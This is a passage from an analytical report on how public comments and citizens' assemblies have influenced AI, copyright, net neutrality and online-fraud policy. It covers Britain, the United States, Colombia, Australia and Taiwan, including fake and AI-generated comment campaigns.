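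The content of the responses may have mattered as much as the number, since a few dozen detailed submissions could have taught ministers about the opt-out's problems. Nandy told the committee that ministers "had not anticipated or fully understood" these problems before the consultation, and that they did not know how to solve them. She attributed part of this to publishers. Ilott said officials had learned about the practical difficulties from the consultation and from later meetings with experts.

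The influence of the artists and newspapers is harder to assess. IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) connects the retreat to McCartney and John in its headline, but the only evidence for the connection is that the retreat followed their campaigning. Celebrities and front pages could turn a technical question about data mining into a political problem, which a consultation response could not. They probably also encouraged the Lords to keep voting, though many peers already cared about the issue. No official has said how much the publicity mattered.

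The influence of the Lords is the easiest to document because it is in the text of the Act. The legal deadline forced ministers to state a position by March 2026, which they might otherwise have put off. SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) traces the reporting duty to the creative industries' rejection of the opt-out. But the Act did not tell ministers what to propose, so the Lords can't take direct credit for the end of the opt-out. Citizens also do not elect the Lords, the chamber that gave the respondents' objections legal force.

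The AI industry's lack of enthusiasm for the opt-out also weakened the case for it. Kendall reminded the committee that many AI companies, large and small, had opposed it for their own reasons. If developers had united behind it, ministers would have had a reason to keep it despite rightsholders' objections.

### What respondents did not get

In practice, the law stays as it is, which is the option 10% of respondents chose. Creators kept the right to refuse permission for copying in Britain, and many regard that as a victory. But the 81% who asked for stronger licensing did not get a new law.

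The gap is more striking on disclosure, where more than 90% of those who answered the question on the online form said developers should reveal the sources of their training material. In January Nandy told the committee that the government had committed to legislating on this, and that she had "not yet heard a reason not to do that". Two months later, the government proposed to work with industry on best practice and to watch how other countries' rules turned out.

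Startups objected that a disclosure duty requiring them to list every work would be expensive, because a single web page can contain material belonging to several owners and no complete register of ownership exists. Developers also worry about trade secrets. To address these concerns, some respondents suggested a public list of datasets and websites, and a right for individual owners to ask whether a particular work was used. The government described the idea in its report but did not adopt it.

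British creators may get some information from foreign laws instead. The European Union requires developers that sell general-purpose models there to publish a summary of their training data, and California has a similar law. Neither requires a list of individual works, so a novelist could learn that a company used a certain collection of books but might still have to check whether it included hers.

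The government also did not change the law on imported models. In a case brought by the photo agency Getty Images against the developer Stability AI, the High Court held that a model trained abroad can infringe British copyright only if it contains copies of protected works. It found no evidence that Stability AI's model contained any. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). A ruling for Getty could help copyright owners whose work developers copied abroad more than the consultation did.

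### After March 2026

Shortly before the government's report, the Lords committee recommended permanently ruling out the opt-out, putting licensing first, and requiring more detailed disclosure than the EU does (Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026)). The government replied on May 15 that it had no current plans to amend copyright law (Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries* (2026)). It promised further work on other subjects, including digital replicas, or AI imitations of a person's voice or face (Slaughter and May's *UK Government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI* (2026)).

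Campaigners then petitioned for a legal duty to disclose training data. Phelan opened the petition, *Protect creators' rights*, on Parliament's website on April 29. The Writers' Guild of Great Britain, a union for screenwriters and authors, asked readers of its *Writers and AI* page to sign. Petitions on the site need 10,000 signatures to get a government reply and 100,000 for Parliament to consider debating them. This one passed 10,000 in August, and the government replied on August 27 that its review of how creators control their work online would consider such a duty. The reply committed the government to nothing beyond the work it had announced in March.

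By then the new prime minister's government had disbanded the department that led the consultation, as Saran reported in July in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (2026). On October 13 Dinenage wrote to the minister for creative industries to ask who was now responsible for AI and copyright (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She also asked when the government would start a consultation on digital replicas that it had planned for the summer, and when it would publish the review it had cited in its reply to the petition.

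The opt-out could return, since the government has said only that it no longer prefers it. Australia ruled out a data-mining exception in October 2025, and British campaigners cited that decision as an example to follow. A year later, according to IBTimes UK, a leaked plan showed that the Australian government was considering an exception with an opt-out.

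## Written comments in Washington: net neutrality and the AI Action Plan

Written comments carry more legal weight in Washington when an agency is making a binding rule than when it is only collecting ideas. Federal regulators issued binding rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, under three presidents between 2015 and 2024, and millions of people commented on them. President Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 began with a request for ideas, which drew about 10,000 replies.

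### What an agency owes a commenter

For most federal rules, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires an agency to consider the relevant "data, views, or arguments" that people send in. Courts have added a duty to answer significant comments and make agencies show that they did so when someone challenges a rule, according to *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work.

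Courts generally treat a point as significant if it would give the agency a reason to change the rule, assuming it is true. Suppose an agency wants to exempt small dams from inspection because it believes they never fail. An engineer who sends records of three failures has raised a significant point, and the agency must explain why the exemption still makes sense or drop it. If 100,000 people write only that they dislike the exemption, the agency can answer them all in one sentence.

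Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to read and answer comments as federal officials, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the act does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Many commenters assume it does. According to the announcement of the Federalist Society's panel discussion *Public Input in Agency Rulemaking*, the public tends to see commenting as a vote, while regulators value comments only for technical information. An agency may still choose to treat a large number of comments as a sign of public opinion, and ACUS took no position on whether it should.

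Agencies must follow the same procedure to repeal a rule as to make one, so a new president can't simply cancel the previous president's regulations. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public, made this point during the net neutrality fight. This requirement is why net neutrality kept coming back for public comment.

An agency doesn't have to respond to the comments it receives on a request for information, and the request produces no rule that a court could strike down. If the agency later wants to make a rule, it has to publish a draft and ask for comments again.

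### One question under three presidents

An internet provider controls the connection between a household and every website the household visits. Without rules, the provider could slow down a video service that competes with its own, or sell faster delivery to websites that can afford it. Whether the government can stop this depends on how internet access is legally classified. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and internet companies, can order a "telecommunications service", such as a phone line, to treat everyone equally, but it has little power over an "information service".

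The FCC has five members, and the president's party normally holds three seats. Each of the decisions below passed 3–2 along party lines.

| Decision | FCC majority | What it did | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Democratic | Adopted strong net neutrality rules | Upheld them in 2016 |
| December 2017 | Republican | Repealed the rules | Upheld most of the repeal in 2019 |
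| April 2024 | Democratic | Restored the rules | Struck them down in January 2025 |

The 2015 net neutrality rules are the best evidence that comments can work, because the FCC had first proposed a weaker plan. In May 2014 its chairman, Tom Wheeler, proposed rules that kept the information-service label for internet access and left room for "commercially reasonable" deals over faster delivery. After receiving nearly four million comments, the FCC issued final rules that labeled internet access a telecommunications service and banned blocking, slowing and paid priority.

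Other pressures also favored stronger rules. In January 2014 an appeals court had struck down earlier rules because the FCC had imposed phone-style duties on broadband providers without classifying them as phone-style carriers, which made Wheeler's approach legally awkward from the start. In November, President Obama, who had appointed Wheeler, publicly asked for the strongest rules. The comments probably made it easier for a sympathetic majority to go further than it had planned, but nobody can say whether it would have done so without them.

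Ajit Pai, who became FCC chairman in 2017, had already voted against the 2015 net neutrality rules. The FCC received about 22 million comments on repealing them and went ahead with the repeal.

Santa Clara County in California and its fire service had warned in comments that repealing net neutrality could endanger public safety, since emergency services depend on internet connections. In 2019 the appeals court ruled that the FCC had not met its legal duty to deal with the issue properly, and sent it back to the agency along with two others. Techdirt's *The FCC To Field More Comments On Net Neutrality* (2020), which is strongly critical of the repeal, reported that the FCC would have to take comments again. The FCC did so and kept the repeal in October 2020. A few specific comments had forced the agency to reopen its decision, which millions of others had not done, but the result was a better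 explanation and no change in the rule.

Public comments could not have saved the net neutrality rules restored in 2024, because the appeals court decided that internet access is an information service under the law Congress wrote. Six months earlier, the Supreme Court had told judges to stop deferring to agencies when a law is unclear. Supporters of national net neutrality now need Congress to act.

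Californians still have net neutrality because their legislature passed its own law in 2018. The 2019 ruling also threw out the FCC's blanket ban on such state laws.

### The fake comments of 2017

The New York attorney general's office investigated the comments on the net neutrality repeal and reported in May 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, broke the total down by source.

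| Who generated the fake comments | Position | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign paid for by Broadband for America, an industry group | For repeal | More than 8.5 million |
| A 19-year-old in California | Against repeal | More than 7.7 million |
| A source that investigators could not identify | Against repeal | More than 1.6 million |

The fakes were therefore split almost evenly, with slightly more against repeal than for it. The industry's campaign cost $4.2 million, or about 50 cents a comment, and also sent half a million fake letters to Congress. Its aim, according to internal documents, was to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover". The campaign hired lead generators, firms that collect people's contact details for marketers. These firms attached names and addresses they already held to comments those people had never agreed to send. One firm used information stolen in a data breach.

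New York's attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, so they had not broken state law. Three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million. More firms paid in May 2023, and Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine* (2023) described the penalty as trivial.

Brookings' *Net neutrality debate exposes weaknesses of public comment system* describes a Wall Street Journal survey of people whose names appeared on comments at several agencies. Of the 19,000 who replied, 41% said they had never submitted one. Some of the comments they denied submitting were addressed to the Department of Labor and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rather than the FCC.

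The fake comments may have damaged the decision less than their number suggests. Handan-Nader (2022), in *Do fake online comments pose a threat to regulatory policymaking?*, studied nearly 24 million comments, in which fakes outnumbered the rest by three to one, and checked which ones the FCC cited in its final order. Officials still cited much of the relevant information because they got it from interest groups, as they always had. But the fakes may have distorted what officials learned about how many people had mobilized. Relying on interest groups protected the FCC from spam, but it also meant that officials were unlikely to be looking for letters from ordinary people, real or fake.

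### What the real commenters wanted

To exclude fake comments, Ryan Singel of Stanford University used about 800,000 that the data scientist Jeff Kao had picked out because their wording did not match any form letter or fraud campaign. In *Filtering Out the Bots*, Singel (2018) reported that 99.7% of these opposed the repeal. According to Education Week (2018), that figure comes from reading 1,000 of the comments by hand, all but three of which were opposed. If those 1,000 were a random sample, opposition among all 800,000 was almost certainly above 99%.

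Singel matched 646,041 of the comments to congressional districts, or about 1,500 per district. Support for net neutrality was strong in both Republican and Democratic districts.

A study commissioned by Broadband for America had reached a very different answer. It found that 69.9% of comments favored repeal after removing fakes and unverifiable comments from abroad, according to *Bots Lose, Real Americans Win With the Internet Policy Debate*, an opinion article in Morning Consult. The study appeared years before investigators traced 8.5 million fakes to the group's campaign. If many of those fakes remained in the study's count, it would have overstated support for repeal by a wide margin.

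Singel's method is biased too, because it leaves out everyone who signed a form letter. Vice's *99.7 Percent of Unique FCC Comments Favored Net Neutrality* quotes Singel's caution that comments sent through online campaigns are not all fake. Many real supporters of repeal may have used a form letter instead of writing their own. As in the British copyright consultation, the respondents chose themselves, so 99.7% is not an estimate of public opinion. It does show that the people who made the most effort were nearly unanimous, though the FCC could lawfully decide against them.

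### The request for an AI Action Plan

In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called for removing barriers to American leadership in AI and for an action plan within 180 days. On February 6 the White House's science and technology office asked the public what the plan should include, through the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025). The wording favored certain answers. According to NITRD, the federal office that collected the replies, the plan was meant to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and keep unnecessarily burdensome requirements from hampering companies.

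The comment period closed on March 15, and the government published 10,068 submissions in April after removing duplicates and irrelevant ones. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, used AI to extract recommendations from all of them. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) reports that 9,313 submissions came from individuals and that about 95% of those concerned copyright. Many of these comments focused on the harm to artists.

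Over 90% of individual submissions were extremely short, negative in tone and without a substantive proposal, and around 40% were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym. IFP then selected the 721 submissions from organizations that it considered most likely to contain policy ideas, and found 4,784 recommendations in them, an average of between six and seven each.

The filter makes sense for a policy staffer who needs proposals to work on, but it excludes the people who most wanted to be heard. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) also set aside 485 submissions as vague or unserious, including "Please bring some data centers to Utah!" But it kept 463 others that lacked detailed recommendations, and found that their writers mostly regarded training on creative work as theft and that many feared losing their jobs. Officials can't learn how to write a licensing law from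 short comments, but they can learn that thousands of people think they are owed money.

When the White House announced the publication of the comments, it said they reflected Americans' deep interest in AI. Its examples of the topics people raised were chip manufacturing, supply chains, model development, workforce training and scientific research. It did not mention copyright, the subject of nearly nine in ten submissions.

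### Which requests appear in the plan

The White House published the plan on July 23, 2025. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared it with organizations' comments. The table combines that comparison, the positions that Carvão and colleagues describe, and the summary of the plan's support for open models in National Law Review's *A Closer Look at America's AI Action Plan* (2025).

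| Request | Who made it | In the July 2025 plan? |
|---|---|---|
| More electricity and faster permits for data centers | Companies and many other organizations | Yes, and the plan went further than they had suggested |
| AI education and job training | Carnegie Mellon University, Amazon, Google and many others | Yes |
| A continuing role for NIST, the federal standards agency | Many organizations | Yes, but with politically contested topics cut from its guidance on AI risk |
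| Support for open models | IBM, Meta and others | Yes |
| Stronger export controls | Anthropic and others | Yes, with more emphasis than most commenters gave them |
| One federal rule in place of state AI laws | OpenAI, Google and venture capital investors | Partly, by steering federal money away from states with burdensome laws |
| Safeguards for high-risk uses of AI | Many organizations | No, apart from support for testing and research |
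| A national privacy law | Many organizations | No |
| Protection for copyrighted work | Nearly all the individuals and numerous organizations | No |

How often people asked for something did not predict whether they got it. IFP found that the organizations' recommendations most often concerned standards and regulation, infrastructure, and data and intellectual property. The plan included most of what commenters wanted on infrastructure, but on the other two topics it left out the safeguards, the privacy law and copyright.

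The White House also added items to the plan that few organizations had asked for, especially a campaign against "woke AI", which became an executive order the same day. Unlike the plan, which is only advice, the order binds federal agencies.

### Why a match is weak evidence

Companies whose requests for data center permits appeared in the plan may have had no effect on it. The administration wanted to expand energy production and cut regulation before anyone commented, and it stated the goal of cutting regulation in its request for information. Large companies could also reach officials through meetings and campaign money, so any influence they had might not have come from their written comments. Republicans in Congress had also tried to stop states from enforcing their AI laws before the plan took up the idea.

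Better evidence would be a proposal that appeared in a submission before the administration had ever mentioned it, and then in the plan in similar words. The White House published no draft and no account of how its staff used the replies, so outsiders lack the baseline for comparing the final text that they had in the British copyright case.

Critics thought the industry's influence on the AI Action Plan was obvious. More than 90 advocacy groups and unions published a rival "People's AI Action Plan", and the directors of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the official plan was "written by Big Tech interests", according to Tech Brew (2025). The plan does suit the industry better than it suits anyone else who commented, but the companies did not all want the same things. It left out Anthropic's request that the government require safety tests if there was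 evidence that models posed critical national security risks, and OpenAI's request for federal backing for training on copyrighted work.

The plan left out copyright, which was a mixed result for AI companies. In his speech announcing the plan, Trump argued that copyright enforcement should not go so far that it holds back innovation. If staff had put that view into the plan, creators would have been worse off. The 8,850 comments may have made officials more cautious, or officials may only have wanted to stay out of a question that was before the courts. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

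Later that year the White House asked which regulations were holding AI back. The request drew hundreds of comments, and the industry "embraced it fully", according to Axios' *White House fields feedback on AI red tape* (2025). People who wanted more regulation could also comment, but the White House hadn't asked which regulations to add.

### Comments generated with AI

The 2017 fakes were fairly easy to spot because so many used the same wording. The Technology Policy Institute's *Critiques of 2017 FCC Comment Process Also Apply to 2014* predicted that the next controversial issue would bring mass submissions "designed to look like unique letters". Language models make such letters easy to produce. They also undermine the method Singel relied on, since unusual wording no longer suggests that a person wrote the comment.

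The best-documented recent case comes from Southern California. In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, the regional air pollution regulator, voted on rules that would have set fees for new gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than a handful of comments, but this one drew more than 20,000 opposing emails. The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5.

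A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that sells an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign but did not say who had paid for it.

The evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. According to Planning Magazine, it is not clear how the campaign used AI, and the regulator did not definitively conclude that AI had written the emails. The regulator's staff contacted about 175 of the senders to check whether they had sent them. Five replied, and three of them said they had not sent anything. This is serious because it suggests that someone used real people's names without permission, but five replies are too few to show how common this was. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share of false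 names could be from about 15% to 95%. CiviClick's chief executive said the campaign had contacted more than half a million people, so thousands of real residents could have agreed to send a message.

The effect on the vote is also uncertain. People inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. The rules would have passed if two members had voted the other way, so a small influence would have been enough to change the result. But the federal prosecutor for the area had threatened to sue if the board penalized gas appliances, and a federal court had struck down a similar policy in Berkeley in 2023. Klink also pointed out that almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. Some of the roughly 250 people who took part in the meeting were worried about the cost of replacing their appliances.

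State lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate an AI astroturf campaign, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026). An astroturf campaign is a paid campaign made to look spontaneous.

A board like this one may be easier to mislead than a federal agency because its members include local elected politicians, who have good reason to care how many residents object. A federal agency that follows the law closely can ignore the number of objections and look for new arguments. But AI could still burden federal agencies by producing thousands of plausible technical objections, each of which staff would have to check before deciding that it was not significant.

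Until recently, people could inflate a comment total without AI. On Regulations.gov, the site most federal agencies use, anyone who attached a file could claim that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to the public total. Marcum and Haddad tested this on a land management proposal, and the count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day (*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, 2026). News reports had cited about 500,000 comments on a 2026 proposal to change the rules for federal grants, but the agency had posted fewer than 165,000.

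A maintenance order for one Airbus model showed 656,575 comments received and four posted. Marcum and Haddad could not prove that someone had inflated the first figure, though they could think of no other explanation. In a random sample of 300 proposed rules, the two counts matched closely for most. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question from the form on September 4, 2026, but left the old totals in place.

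### How agencies are responding

In 2021, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) distinguished three kinds of comments that people tend to call fake. A mass comment may come from a real person who signed a form letter. A computer-generated comment may be one that a real person read and agreed with. A falsely attributed comment carries the name of someone who never sent it, and submitting one can be a crime. ACUS recommended that agencies group identical comments but still count them, label those they know a computer wrote, and let people request the removal of comments falsely sent in their names.

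The recommendations are not binding. A House bill, H.R. 9643, would give every agency head a year to set a policy on computer-generated and mass comments (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Some agencies were considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). California's air regulator was considering a check that each sender is human. In October 2026, ACUS asked the public for its views on how agencies process comments.

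Screening can harm honest commenters. People increasingly use AI to help them write, and *Planning Magazine* notes that such tools could in theory help residents sharpen their arguments. A filter that rejects anything that seems AI-written would block these people's comments along with fraudulent ones. Identity checks target stolen names more directly, but they could deter people who fear retaliation. About 40% of the individuals who commented on the AI Action Plan did not give a recognizable name.

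Agencies have begun using AI to help write rules. Former federal officials warned that courts could overturn those rules, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Software can group a million near-identical letters far faster than staff can. But if it grouped a letter like Santa Clara County's with them and nobody answered it, the agency could lose in court, as the FCC did in 2019.

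## How consultation design matters: three governments' AI consultations and Taiwan's assembly

American comment procedures leave people to find out about consultations on their own, and they favor those who can write like lawyers. Governments can design the process differently. In 2023 and 2024 the United States, Colombia and Australia invited the public to comment on AI policy, but gave people very different amounts of time and help. Taiwan sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and brought 447 people together online for an afternoon of discussion. In July 2024 its legislature passed a law on fraudulent online advertisements, some of which use AI-generated likenesses of celebrities.

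### Three invitations to comment

Aaronson and Moreno compared the three open invitations. They picked governments that publish the comments they receive, listed everyone who responded, and grouped the respondents by how they described themselves. They examined how each government announced its call, what background material it supplied, whether it tried to reach a broad public, who answered, and what it did with the answers. The rates per million in the table are based on populations of about 335 million, 52 million and 27 million.

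| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Open-weight AI models | Draft national AI roadmap | Safe and responsible AI |
| Open for comment | Five weeks, early 2024 | Nine days, early 2024 | Nine weeks, mid-2023 |
| Publicity | Speeches at think tanks, official notice | Posts on the ministry's website and social media | Website, a virtual town hall, 11 roundtables |
| Responses | 326 | 73 | 510 |
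| Responses per million people | 1 | 1.4 | 19 |
| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) | Individuals (36% of published responses) |

The US notice contained nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Aaronson and Moreno describe the American respondents as insiders, but this is hard to confirm because 241 of the 326 were individuals and a third of those gave no name. Alan Davidson, who led the agency, said in a speech on March 21, 2024, six days before the consultation closed, that the agency had "listened to concerns" from it. According to Aaronson and Moreno, the agency's final report did not show how the comments had influenced it.

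Colombia's science ministry released its draft roadmap two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the call for comments, and one respondent had trouble finding it. The ministry first posted about the consultation on social media five days before the deadline. Six days after the deadline, it published a final version with the same structure and content. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had analyzed the comments and incorporated the relevant ones. Staff had enough time to read the 73 responses, but the ministry did not identify any passage it had changed because of them.

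Australia supplied a discussion paper and held events with a total attendance of 549, more than the number of written submissions. Time and publicity probably explain part of its much higher response rate. But during the consultation, a royal commission also reported on Robodebt, a government program that had unlawfully used automated methods to claim money back from welfare recipients. Australians therefore had an unusually good reason at the time to care about how officials use algorithms.

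### Australia's reply

Aaronson and Moreno concluded that none of the three governments was responsive, because none had really changed its policies after reading the comments. They rated all three the same on a version of the IAP2 spectrum expanded with two steps, "acknowledge" and "responsive".

Their own account of Australia doesn't fit that verdict very well. In January 2024 the Australian government published an interim response that summarized the submissions and set out its plans. The government created a temporary expert group to help design AI safeguards, citing submissions that had asked for specialist oversight, and promised to consider a permanent body. It also responded to suggestions in particular submissions, including ones from the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous individual. Few of the people who commented on the White House's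 AI Action Plan received anything comparable.

Australia therefore seems to have met the "consult" standard, so Aaronson and Moreno's verdict looks too harsh there, though right for Colombia and the United States. They were looking for a change in policy, however, and an expert group that stopped work on September 30, 2024 was a small change. Officials may also have planned the group before they read the submissions.

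Aaronson and Moreno recommend advertising consultations through celebrities and other trusted people, and holding regular online town halls. Both would probably bring in more people, but still only those who chose to come. Bertelsmann Stiftung similarly says that many participation exercises mostly reach the "usual suspects". Inviting people at random is one way to address this.

### How Taiwan's assembly worked

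A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lottery to resemble the population, which studies an issue and makes recommendations. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs commissioned one for March 23, 2024 from National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, which ran it with Stanford University. The official subject was how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity". That covered false news and deepfakes (realistic AI-generated images or recordings of people), but not advertising in particular. The process, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, went as follows:

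1. The ministry texted 200,000 random mobile numbers from 111, the number the government uses for official messages.
2. From the 1,760 people who sent valid replies, the organizers chose a group that matched the population by gender, age and region. They also recruited some digital workers separately.
3. Participants received a booklet with arguments for and against each proposal. Seven outside experts had advised on its contents.
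4. On the day, participants watched two short videos and split into 44 groups of about ten. Software limited speaking time and encouraged quieter people to talk.
5. Each group chose two questions, and a panel of experts answered questions in a session for everyone.
6. Participants answered a questionnaire before and after the discussions.

Fewer than 1% of the people who received a text replied, so the lottery reduced self-selection but didn't remove it. About 88% of the participants had a college education or higher. The organizers wanted about 54% of participants to be people who use a computer or the internet at work, matching the national figure, but 93% said they did. The ministry weighted the results by gender, age and region, which doesn't correct for education. People who rarely use computers, some of whom may be easier to deceive, were underrepresented.

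The table shows how support for some of the proposals changed during the afternoon.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Require labels on AI-generated content | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| Heavily fine platforms whose misuse of AI harms information integrity | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| Suspend AI systems that break the standards until their owners fix them | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Make platforms disclose the algorithms they use to analyze content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

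Large majorities of participants already favored regulation when they arrived, and discussion made them slightly more cautious. The ministry would have gotten nearly the same answers on labels and fines from an ordinary survey. The discussion changed many minds only on algorithms, and the ministry did not explain why in its report. Participants also agreed with statements that are hard to reconcile. About 85% thought platforms should have the primary responsibility for information integrity, and 86% thought the government should.

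### From the assembly's ideas to the law

Audrey Tang, digital minister at the time, gives a more dramatic account. According to Tang, one group wanted platforms to mark every advertisement as a probable scam unless the advertiser had signed it digitally. Another wanted platforms to fully compensate anyone cheated by an unsigned advertisement, and a third wanted to slow down connections to TikTok if the company ignored the rules. A language model then combined the groups' ideas into a package, which Tang says more than 85% of participants were happy with and the rest could live with.

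The ministry's report doesn't mention these three ideas or a vote on a package. The two accounts may be compatible, since the software transcribed the discussions while the report mostly covers the questionnaire. But the questionnaire is the better-documented source.

The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act passed in July 2024. The table compares the proposals with the act as Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* describes it.

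| Proposal | Source | In the act? |
|---|---|---|
| Mark unsigned advertisements as probable scams | Group discussion | Partly. Platforms must verify who places and pays for an advertisement, and a digital signature is one accepted method |
| Make platforms cover victims' losses | Group discussion | Partly. A platform shares liability if it fails in its duties, such as removing a suspected scam within 24 hours of an official notice |
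| Slow down platforms that ignore the rules | Group discussion | Yes, for serious violations, and the government can also block them |
| Label AI-generated content | Questionnaire | Only in advertisements that show a person's likeness |
| Impose heavy fines | Questionnaire | Yes, up to NT$10 million (about $345,000), or more in serious cases |
| Disclose algorithms | Questionnaire | No |

The act resembles the ideas Tang describes and leaves out the proposal that lost the most support during the discussions. The duty to verify advertisers took effect on January 1, 2025, more than nine months after the assembly. Tang's claim that the law regulated these advertisements within two months is therefore wrong, though the Cabinet had approved the bill by then.

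### Would Taiwan have passed the law anyway?

Taiwan had been tightening its rules on online fraud for at least a year before the assembly. In May 2023 legislators raised the maximum sentence for fraud using deepfakes to seven years, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan amends criminal law to curb fraud using deepfakes* (2023). That autumn, platforms began to face a fine of NT$120,000 for each fraudulent investment advertisement they failed to remove within 24 hours of a police notice, as Chung and Chung reported in *Platforms have 24 hours to remove fraudulent posts*. Another 2023 law required platforms to verify anyone who advertised financial products.

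The government also had a strong reason to do more. *政府防制電信網路詐欺之對策與檢討*, a study by Taiwan's government watchdog, the Control Yuan, reported a record number of telecom and online fraud cases in 2023, more than 20,000. It describes two successive national anti-fraud plans and a series of amended laws.

In early April 2024, about two weeks after the assembly, the Cabinet called ministries together to draft a dedicated law, according to an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2024). By May it had approved a bill that included bandwidth limits for platforms and required foreign platforms to appoint a legal representative in Taiwan, as Chin reported in *Cabinet approves bills targeting scams*. Given this timing, the assembly could have influenced the details, but the ministry's report says only that the citizens' opinions corresponded to the Cabinet's draft. Liu's case record, *Deliberative Polling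 on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024), lists changes in people's knowledge, attitudes and behavior as the assembly's effects. It does not mention the act, although Liu updated the record in December 2024, after the act had passed.

Taiwan would probably have passed some version of the law without the assembly. If the assembly changed the bill, it most likely did so through the Cabinet's harsher penalties, such as bandwidth limits, because the 2023 rules on investment advertisements relied on fines. But no published draft from before March 23 is available for comparison. The assembly may also have helped the bill pass. Tang says officials showed legislators that the package had support across ideological lines.

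The Ministry of Digital Affairs says it also discussed the assembly's subjects with Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI on April 17. It also consulted Meta while writing the law and its regulations, the Taipei Times (2025) reported when the ministry first fined the company.

### Fraudulent advertisements after the law

The earlier 24-hour rule had not stopped the advertisements. From late June 2023 to the end of June 2024, police asked platforms to remove more than 130,000 fraudulent investment advertisements, but similar ones kept appearing, according to the National Police Agency's *公布113年第二季網路廣告平臺業者刊登違法投資廣告 國內知名人士重複遭冒用* (2024).

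The best evidence on what changed comes from a Reuters investigation of Meta's internal documents, which Carrier Management (2025) republished. Regulators told Meta they would fine it $180,000 for every fraudulent advertisement from an unverified advertiser. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profits in Taiwan, and Meta complied.

Taiwan's ministry told Reuters that stricter rules had cut advertisements for investment scams by 96% and those impersonating people by 94%. Meta's own tests found that verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by up to 29%. Verification alone probably accounts for much less than a 96% reduction. Meta tested only that measure, while the ministry's figures cover two kinds of scam and came after the government had also introduced its own AI scanning system and a website where citizens could report fraud.

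Tang has called the problem "all but solved in Taiwan", which goes too far. In December 2025 legislators were still urging the ministry to strengthen its oversight of advertising platforms (Taipei Times, 2025). The Ministry of Digital Affairs reported that Meta removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026. That figure doesn't show how many people still see, since it would rise if fraudsters tried harder or if Meta got better at catching them. There is better evidence that Taiwan has become a harder target: a reporter who tried to buy fake investment advertisements from Meta in late 2025 could not place them in Taiwan or Singapore, which both require verification (Taipei Times, 2025).

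The protection Taiwan's citizens won moved some of the harm to people in other countries, who had no part in the assembly or the law. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same advertisements more often in other countries, so the company recovered much of the lost revenue. According to one internal document, the harm would move abroad in the same way.

### Assemblies with no decision to influence

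Taiwan's assembly met when the government was about to draft a law, but when Britain's People's Panel on AI met, there was no bill or draft policy for its recommendations to change. The campaign group Connected by Data convened the panel in November 2023, during the week of the government's AI Safety Summit. About a dozen people, selected to reflect the diversity of the public, attended public events held around the summit, discussed what they had heard and wrote recommendations. The government had not commissioned the panel or promised to respond to it.

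Taiwan had a similar experience in August and September 2023, when its Ministry of Digital Affairs held workshops in Taipei and Tainan on how AI would affect society, according to the ministry's *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly*. Participants concluded that people would have to keep learning new skills and that the government should shape rules for AI. Those conclusions are sensible but too general to turn into a law. An assembly is much more useful to a ministry that is already writing a bill.

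### Objections to assemblies

Critics object that assemblies are expensive for the number of people they involve. Bertelsmann Stiftung agrees that they take many resources, are hard to scale up and tend to be isolated from the wider public debate. Taiwan's online format reduced the expense by avoiding travel and hotels and using software to moderate. But it lasted an afternoon, which allowed less time for learning than the months some assemblies spend on a subject. The isolation is harder to overcome than the expense. Tang suggests that people who received no text message had a voice through friends and family who did. That is generous, because only about one in 50,000 people in Taiwan took part in the discussions.

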